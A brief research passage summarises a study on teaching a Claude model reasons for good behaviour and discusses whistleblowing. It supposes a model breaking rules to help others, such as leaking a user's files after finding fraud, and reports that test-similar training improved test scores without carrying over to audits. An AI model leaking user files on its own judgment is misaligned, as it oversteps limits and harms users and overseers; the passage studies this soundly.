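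In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases similar to the test improved the model's results on that test but not in separate audits.

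These results suggest that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples of correct behaviour do. They are only indirect evidence about whistleblowing, because a model that has learned not to misbehave for its own benefit may still break a rule to help someone else. Teaching reasons could even make that more likely, if the model learns to care about victims more than it learns to respect limits on how to help them. Developers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the reasons for the rule against whistleblowing, and comparing how often each leaks a user's files after finding fraud.
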